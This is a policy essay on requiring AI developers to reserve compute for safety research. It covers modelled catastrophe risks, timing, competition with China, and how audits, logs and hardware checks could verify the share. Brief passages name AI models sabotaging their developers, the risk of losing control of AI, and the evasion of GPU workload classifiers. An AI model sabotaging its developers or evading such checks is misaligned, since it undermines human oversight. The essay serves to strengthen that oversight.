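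Real developers fall on both sides of the 64 percent line. Gan cites estimates that R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capabilities research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research. Tom's Hardware's estimate for the same months, which leaves out free users, was about 66 percent. Subtracting the 6 percent of R&D that went to safety leaves about 62 percent, just below the line.

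Gan gives another argument for taking the safety share from research compute. Anthropic reports more demand than it can serve, yet keeps most of its compute for other uses. It apparently values another chip-hour of research more than the revenue from selling that chip-hour, partly because research helps it stay ahead of competitors. A regulator who also counts the risk of catastrophe would value that research less than the company does.

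A law that only sets a minimum safety share lets the developer decide where that compute comes from, and a company that values research more than sales would probably take it from customers. To take the compute from capabilities research instead, a rule also has to protect the customer share, as the AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum does.

### Spending the compute early

A regulator in Gan's model does better by giving safety research a large share at first and reducing it later. The table compares plans that use the same service budget and keep capabilities research at 50 percent throughout.

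| Plan | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 5% | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change, at 30 percent of the way to full capability | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Up to twelve levels | More than a third at first, 5% from halfway | 51.0% |

Knowledge gained early reduces all the hazard still to come, so it protects far more than knowledge gained near the end. Setting compute aside for safety early also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then. A tenth of its compute could provide far more valuable services late in the takeoff period than early on.

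The early period still takes up most of the schedule. At full speed, the developer needs about 12 of the 18 months to get 30 percent of the way, because research starts slowly and then accelerates. Under the plan with one change, customers would therefore have 24 percent of compute instead of 45 percent for about a year. Because total compute doubles every six months, they would be back to their original amount after five or six months, though they would still have much less than they would have had otherwise.

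If the probability of catastrophe without regulation is 25 percent instead of 75, the best customer-funded plan reduces it to about 14 percent. Gan changes only the starting probability, and the plan cuts total hazard by about 49 percent in both cases, so this result isn't independent support for the one at 75 percent. Starting from 10 percent, the same plan would reduce the probability to 5.3 percent.

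All these outputs come from a single preprint and rest on assumed risks. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that strict limits on risk could lower it to around 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. Gan converts the 40 percent guess into a value for σ by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by the same amount. If the pause instead left a 30 or 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance under the best customer-funded plan would be about 43 or 58 percent, respectively, instead of 51. Gan describes the numbers as consequences of these judgments, not as estimates of the real danger.

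The productivity of safety research matters most. In a variant where safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, the probability of catastrophe is 97.9 percent without regulation. A constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent. If safety research is that unproductive, a moderate increase in compute does almost nothing, and policymakers would need better methods or much more time.

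The case for spending early also assumes that lessons from weaker models remain fully useful for stronger ones. Amodei's view that researchers could learn little about dangerous systems from the models of 2023 suggests otherwise. Gan tests the assumption by letting safety research become more productive as models improve. Productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period to reverse the advice to favour safety over customers early on. If early knowledge also lost half its value by the end, a smaller rise could be enough.

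### When safety research also advances capabilities

A safety share slows capabilities less than it appears to if some of the safety work also advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project's plan gives 5 percent of compute to capabilities and 25 percent to safety, but the project assumes that a fifth of the safety compute in effect advances capabilities. That makes the effective capabilities share 5 + 5 = 10 percent. If half of the safety compute did so, the share would be 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 percent.

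Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If ε = 1/2 and capabilities research used 50 percent of compute beforehand, reducing its effective share to 10 percent slows it to √(10/50), or 45 percent, of its former pace. With an effective share of 17.5 percent, the pace is √(17.5/50), or 59 percent. The last column applies the same formula to the whole takeoff period, including the growth of compute.

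| Safety compute that spills over | Effective capabilities share | Initial pace of research | Delay to the end of the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 32% | 15 months |
| One fifth, as assumed | 10% | 45% | 10 months |
| Half | 17.5% | 59% | 6 months |
| All | 30% | 77% | 3 months |

These delays don't account for spillover from the original 5 percent. The AI Futures Project makes its projections with a different model, so the table is useful mainly for comparing the rows. Even if all the safety research were really capabilities research, reserving at least 70 percent of compute for customers would still slow progress. Without that minimum, a developer could meet a 25 percent safety share entirely from customers' compute, and any spillover would then speed up capabilities progress.

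Spillover also makes it harder to set the safety share in advance. Gan imagines a regulator who must choose constant shares before knowing how safety research works, and compares 13 ways it might work. In the ten without spillover, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.28 percentage points higher under the regulator's choice than under the best constant shares a fully informed regulator could have chosen. With spillover, the gap reaches 5.9 points in the main example.

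Under the fixed rule, spillover raises the danger only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But it also brings better models to customers sooner, so the rule reduces their service less than the regulator planned for. A regulator who knew this would have required more safety research, up to the loss of service it had been willing to accept. This supports the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a low share, measure the spillover and then adjust.

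### Extra time at the wrong stage

The AI Futures Project itself points out a serious weakness of constant shares. They add most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, but a slowdown is most valuable late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with alignment.

Gan's formulas show how lopsided this can be. The next table compares imposing an effective capabilities share of 10 percent from the start with waiting until capability is halfway to its endpoint.

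| | First half of capability | Second half | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | None |
| Limit from the start | 24.5 months | 3.7 months | 10.2 months |
| Limit from the halfway point | 15.1 months | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |

A limit imposed from the start adds more than nine months to the first half but less than one month to the second, because the developer has far more chips by then. Imposing the limit at the halfway point instead doubles the length of the second half but delays the end by only three months.

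felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, makes a similar case with the idea of a critical window. This is the range of capability in which preparation is most useful but models are not yet very dangerous. A six-month pause before the window opens adds no time inside it. It could even shorten that time, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and developers catch up quickly afterwards. The post recommends limits on R&D compute that regulators can tighten as models approach the window. Developers would get a higher limit if they could show that they were able to manage faster progress safely, which would reward safety research without prescribing its share.

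In Gan's model, by contrast, when research cuts are worthwhile, the best plans make most of them at the start. An early cut delays every later capability, so safety knowledge has more time to build up before each one arrives, and the developer spends the extra months at levels where its models pose little risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well lessons from weaker models apply to more dangerous ones. An extra year with weaker models is valuable if the lessons apply, but mostly wasted if researchers need to study models close to the dangerous ones.

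Another option is to stop developers from using their newest models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would allow faster progress than minimum shares would at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones. A commenter on the project's post objected that capabilities could build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it would be hard to define when training ends.

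Waiting for the dangerous stage also has practical risks. By the time everyone agrees that an Automated Coder exists, developers may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Another reader estimated that a new US law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Others replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government already pressures AI companies without a specific law. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, so that officials can work out the details before they need a stricter rule.

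### Rivals abroad

The most common political objection is that slowing American developers would let China overtake them. One commenter argued that if AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, it is even more important for the West to build it first.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months in raw capability. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the US. Slower American progress would therefore slow China too. The group also argues that with today's weak security, racing ahead might only let China steal stronger models soon after American companies build them.

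If Chinese dominance became imminent, the US could speed up again. China might also adopt similar rules because it has its own reasons to want safe AI. Experience with domestic limits could help both countries run an international agreement later. Such an agreement could provide years of extra time, while the group expects domestic limits to provide at most about one year.

These replies are reasonable, but they leave a narrow margin. The 70 and 25 percent minimums would use about 10 of the roughly 12 months available with the assumed spillover, and 15 months with none. Some of China's progress would slow along with America's, so the true limit may be looser. But the 12-month figure is an estimate, and a government that waited for clear evidence that China was catching up might find it hard to restart in time. A shorter delay at higher capability would use less of the lead.

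Taking the compute from customers largely avoids the problem. In Gan's main example, plans that take compute only from customers do not delay capabilities, and among the plans tested, also cutting research would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. A government that worries most about China can therefore still require more safety research. But this would give society no extra time to adapt, and the estimate of less than one point depends on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes. Gan also treats the rival as a fixed 12-month deadline and does not model how China or other American companies would respond.

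The commenter's argument for winning the race is much stronger for dangers that depend on who controls AI, such as military domination, than for the danger in Gan's model, where humans lose control of the system. Building a model first does not protect an American company that cannot control it.

### What customers and developers lose

How much customers lose depends on which plan a government chooses. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, their share of compute would rise from Gan's starting level of 45 percent to 70 percent. By Gan's square-root measure, this would give them about 25 percent more value from models of the same quality. But better models would arrive later, which could delay medical or scientific advances as well as more convenient software.

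That gain also requires enough customers, and developers can't be sure that chips bought for training would suit customers' requests. Developers would still have to pay for any idle chips.

By contrast, plans that take the safety share from customers' compute keep new models on schedule, but customers get less use out of each one. Prices would probably rise or usage limits would tighten, and small businesses and free users might lose access first. Gan measures services with an index that does not show who loses them, so a plan that meets the 11.5 percent budget could still be very unfair.

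Developers would also lose revenue, which they need to pay for future chips. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, on the grounds that companies buy most of it years ahead. This assumption is plausible for an 18-month takeoff period but less so for a safety share that lasts a decade. A government setting a permanent rule would have to consider whether lower sales now would leave less compute for safety research later.

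## Checking that the compute went to safety work

When capabilities research passes as safety research, the developer gains compute for its next model. To prevent this, an enforcer can make the developer publish everything it does with the reserved compute, or audit its records of what all its chips did. Requiring publication works because the developer is reluctant to share capabilities research with its competitors. An audit works only if the records are complete and the auditors can tell what each job was for.

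### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project would require companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research and to publish the results of every job run on it. They would also publish all the code, with pre-approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and would have instructions to make sure that any progress in capabilities was still made public. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

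The auditors would then mainly check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding whether it was safety research. The group expects companies to avoid capabilities research under this rule, because they would pay for all the compute but share the benefit with all their competitors.

Suppose a company could use $10 million of chip time for an experiment that would make training cheaper. If it kept the method secret, it would gain $30 million by undercutting its rivals. If it published the method, its rivals would adopt it, prices would fall, and the company would gain only $6 million. A safety experiment of the same size would be worth $2 million to the company, because its products would fail less often.

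| Experiment | Value to the company | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, kept secret | $30 million | $20 million gain |
| Capabilities, published | $6 million | $4 million loss |
| Safety, published | $2 million | $8 million loss |

Publication turns a large profit into a loss, so a company free to use its chips as it liked would not run the capabilities experiment and publish it. But a company under a legal minimum can't save the $10 million, because it has to use the chip time for published work. The capabilities experiment is still worth more to it ($6 million) than safety work ($2 million). In this example, publication reduces the reward for choosing capabilities research from $28 million to $4 million, but doesn't remove it.

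The remaining reward disappears if the company cares mainly about staying ahead, since a method that every rival has gives it no lead. The reward grows if the method suits only the company's own models, because rivals could read about it and still gain nothing. Outside scrutiny helps here, since a company that presented a faster training algorithm as safety research would have to defend this in public. The AI Futures Project thinks publication would make egregious violations easy to notice. The rule also needs a deadline, because a company that could publish a year late would have a year's lead from its method.

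### What companies and governments give up

A company that has to publish its experiments may not want to use its best models and code for them. The AI Futures Project admits that stricter publication requirements could therefore make the safety research less relevant. Researchers might have to test their methods on older or simplified systems, and the results might not carry over to production models. Exceptions for sensitive code would reduce this problem, but a company could also use them to hide capabilities work.

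Foreign competitors would read the findings too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. Reading published research is only one way it follows that work. Publishing more safety research would probably shrink the American lead somewhat, but it could also help Chinese developers make their models safer.

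Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share all its safety information publicly, partly because doing so could help malicious actors.

The AI Futures Project's plan to set the minimum at about 5 percent and raise it later would let regulators work on these problems while little is at stake. Regulators could allow more redactions if companies ran only outdated experiments, and fewer if too much capabilities work appeared.

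The group also considers keeping the research inside the company instead. Outside auditors would check that the reserved compute went to safety research and estimate the spillover, which is how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the minimum accordingly. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute for safety research and discovers a technique that would save 5 percent of a 4,000-unit training run. The technique would save 200 units, so the spillover is 20 percent of the safety compute.

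This would protect trade secrets, but auditors would again have to decide what counts as safety research, and also put a value on ideas that nobody had yet tried at full scale.

### The wider case for open research

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the US and China, would go much further. Under "total research transparency", outsiders could see nearly everything that a company's AI researchers can see, and run the same experiments. Nobody would get direct access to model weights, and customer data would stay private.

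Ajeya Cotra of METR explains the appeal of this idea on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. When METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, it had to send companies a questionnaire in which every question was obviously connected to that risk. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared, because the companies could still redact it. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of getting the blueprints.

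With open research, outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance what to ask for. Rules could also be simpler, because well-informed people, including researchers at rival companies, could object when a project broke the spirit of a rule. This would help a lot with borderline cases in a compute share, because a rival's engineers would probably recognise a training project disguised as safety work sooner than a regulator.

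Cotra concedes that total transparency would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. She expects governments will most likely have to settle for a more limited system based on outside audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also worries that talk of verifying and auditing is ahead of the science, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Counting chip-hours is easier than measuring that risk. An auditor could confirm that a developer used 10 percent of its compute for alignment research, but this would not establish that its models had become any safer.

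### Accounting for every chip-hour

Dean and Larsen would let companies keep their research secret, but require them to record every job that uses their chips. Each entry in the database would give the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | User | Content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
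| Serving outside users | Account or access key | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and transcript | Jobs it watches |

The company would leave out transcripts that it has agreed not to keep.

Links between jobs and the teams responsible for them are important because AI agents can start jobs themselves. If a safety team's agent launches 20 training experiments, an auditor can trace all of them back to the team and ask to see its plan. Dataset records help auditors see how the results were used. If a safety team uses a critic model to clean up a dataset and the company then trains its next model on that data, the dataset should appear in the records of both jobs.

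The company would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Suppose it uses 1,000 hours on H100s, 1,000 on a newer chip that counts as 2.5 H100s, and 1,000 on an older chip that counts as half an H100. The total is 4,000 H100-hours. If all the safety research ran on the older chip, it used a third of the chip-hours but only 12.5 percent of the compute.

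These ratios are debatable, because one chip might be three times as fast as another at training but five times as fast at answering requests. Each disclosure would therefore have to include the ratios. A regulator should also require companies to explain any change to them, since a change could raise the safety share even if the research stayed the same.

The company would next sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. It would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment that isn't in use yet. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure for a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

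| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 percent in the second row follows from their total of 20 percent for all capabilities compute after the change. The change frees 46 percentage points of compute, but 32 go to customers and only 7 go to non-capabilities R&D. A limit on capabilities research therefore does not guarantee a large increase in safety research. The company could even use the 7 points for product development unrelated to safety.

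### Disclosure and the risk of misreporting

Companies would publish these totals regularly, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would also explain the method, describe any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. This would be more informative than most of what AI companies publish now. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims from 12 model creators and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21 percent of them using the information released with them.

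Regular disclosure also makes the random samples of about 30 projects more likely to catch misclassified work. If misclassified projects make up 2 percent of the non-capabilities compute, one sample has about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them, and four samples have about a 91 percent chance, provided the projects continue and each sample is independent. If two experts each spent half a day on every project, reviewing a year's 780 descriptions would take 780 working days, or only three to four full-time staff.

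Dean and Larsen still see a risk of misreporting. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from executives. A company could also meet the letter of the rule without openly lying, for example by classifying doubtful projects in its own favour or using outside compute that its disclosure doesn't cover. They recommend that companies explicitly state that they are not doing these things.

They also want false reports to have legal consequences. A company could start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, and later include it in its financial disclosures or report it under a dedicated regulation. Chief executives and boards would then have a strong reason to check the figures themselves.

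#### An error of 6 percent

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They therefore assume additional auditing when they estimate a 6 percent error.

If the error is 6 percent of all compute, the company in their example could report 11 percent for non-capabilities R&D after the change while using only 5 percent, hardly more than before. If the error is instead 6 percent of each category, the 11 percent would be off by less than one percentage point, and the audit could confirm the increase.

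A minimum share for safety research is also easier to audit than a limit on capabilities research. Lifland divides verification into checking that the compute visible to auditors went where the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute. A limit on capabilities research depends heavily on both checks, because hidden chips could do the work it forbids. Under a safety minimum, auditors can concentrate on the projects the company wants to count toward it.

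Hidden compute matters less in that case because it affects only the total. If a company uses 10 units for safety research and reports a total of 100 but hides another 10, its true safety share is 9.1 percent instead of 10 percent. If half of the reported safety projects were misclassified, the true share would be only about 5 percent.

### What chips and cloud providers can confirm

Auditors can check for hidden compute by comparing a developer's logs with records from other companies. A cloud provider bills its customers for the chips they rent, so it knows how many chips a developer used and for how long. If the bills cover 100,000 chip-hours but the developer's logs contain only 90,000, the developer has to explain the other 10,000. For data centres that the developer owns, auditors can look at chip purchases and electricity use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025)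 includes the amount and allocation of compute in what can be verified now or in the near future.

Measurements from the chips can also help distinguish training from inference. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that a classifier identified training with 98 percent accuracy from readings taken once a second, but was much less reliable against someone who knew how it worked.

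But even a perfect classifier of this kind could not identify safety research, because safety research uses both training and inference, as other work does. Hardware checks could catch a company that claims to use 70 percent of its compute for customers while most of its chips are training models, but not one that labels its capabilities experiments as safety work.

More advanced checks still need development. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that operators could quickly add to existing data centres, mainly for agreements between rival countries. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would build test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre.

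A domestic rule may not need such technology, because a government can punish companies and protect people who report violations. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the penalties were harsh, whistleblower interviews might be enough to verify how much compute companies use to serve customers, although it would still prefer auditors inside them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators this kind of access in October 2026. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this followed concerns about AI companies' influence over independent reviews, since the companies control access and can restrict publication.

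Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, at which Anthropic's staff can share information with its evaluators almost as freely as with a colleague. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

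Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it has defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic describes its compute information as commercially sensitive, so METR might be able to check what share of Anthropic's compute went to safety work but not publish the chip-hours behind that figure.

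OpenAI has planned a more limited arrangement. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report, describes a four-month pilot in which six specialists from Apollo Research will look for signs that models are sabotaging their developers. The specialists will have access to some of the source code, training data, test results and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can restrict access and redact some of the evidence, but can't suppress a conclusion for being unfavourable. The company has also made agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

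These evaluators have the kind of access that a compute audit would need, but their main task is to assess risks from the models. Public disclosures don't yet let outsiders verify a developer's safety share either. Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its R&D compute went to safety is self-reported. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it can help track progress in capabilities but doesn't show how OpenAI uses its compute. As of December 2026, no outside audit of a developer's safety share appears to be public.

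### Choosing between publication and audit

An audit would probably cost very little compared with the compute it covers. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on model credits investigating the Hugging Face incident. Spending that much every two weeks would come to about $10 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's compute bill at its rate in the first half of 2026. But the $400,000 doesn't include staff, and the investigation covered only about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.

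METR also had to keep asking OpenAI, the company it was investigating, for higher usage limits on the models. METR's staff worried about whether the AI systems reading the transcripts were describing them correctly. A regular audit would need a reliable supply of compute and a sample of jobs that people check by hand.

| | Publication | Logging and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Lost trade secrets and less relevant research | Record-keeping and auditors' time |
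| Secrecy | Rivals see most of the code and results | Auditors see the records, and the public sees totals and samples |
| Judgement | Needed mainly for exceptions | Needed to classify every job |
| Readiness | Could start with a small share | Could start with existing records, but needs common categories and auditors with access |

A publication rule still needs some accounting, because a paper doesn't prove how much compute went into it. A company could publish an experiment that took 1,000 chip-hours and claim it took 10,000. Auditors therefore have to match each publication to the computing jobs that produced it, and check that the chip-hours add up to the required share.

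A developer could start by publishing the safety research that reveals little about its best models and letting auditors examine the rest in private. Grants to universities are simpler to check because academics usually want to publish their work, and if they use a public computing centre, its operator has its own record of the chip-hours.
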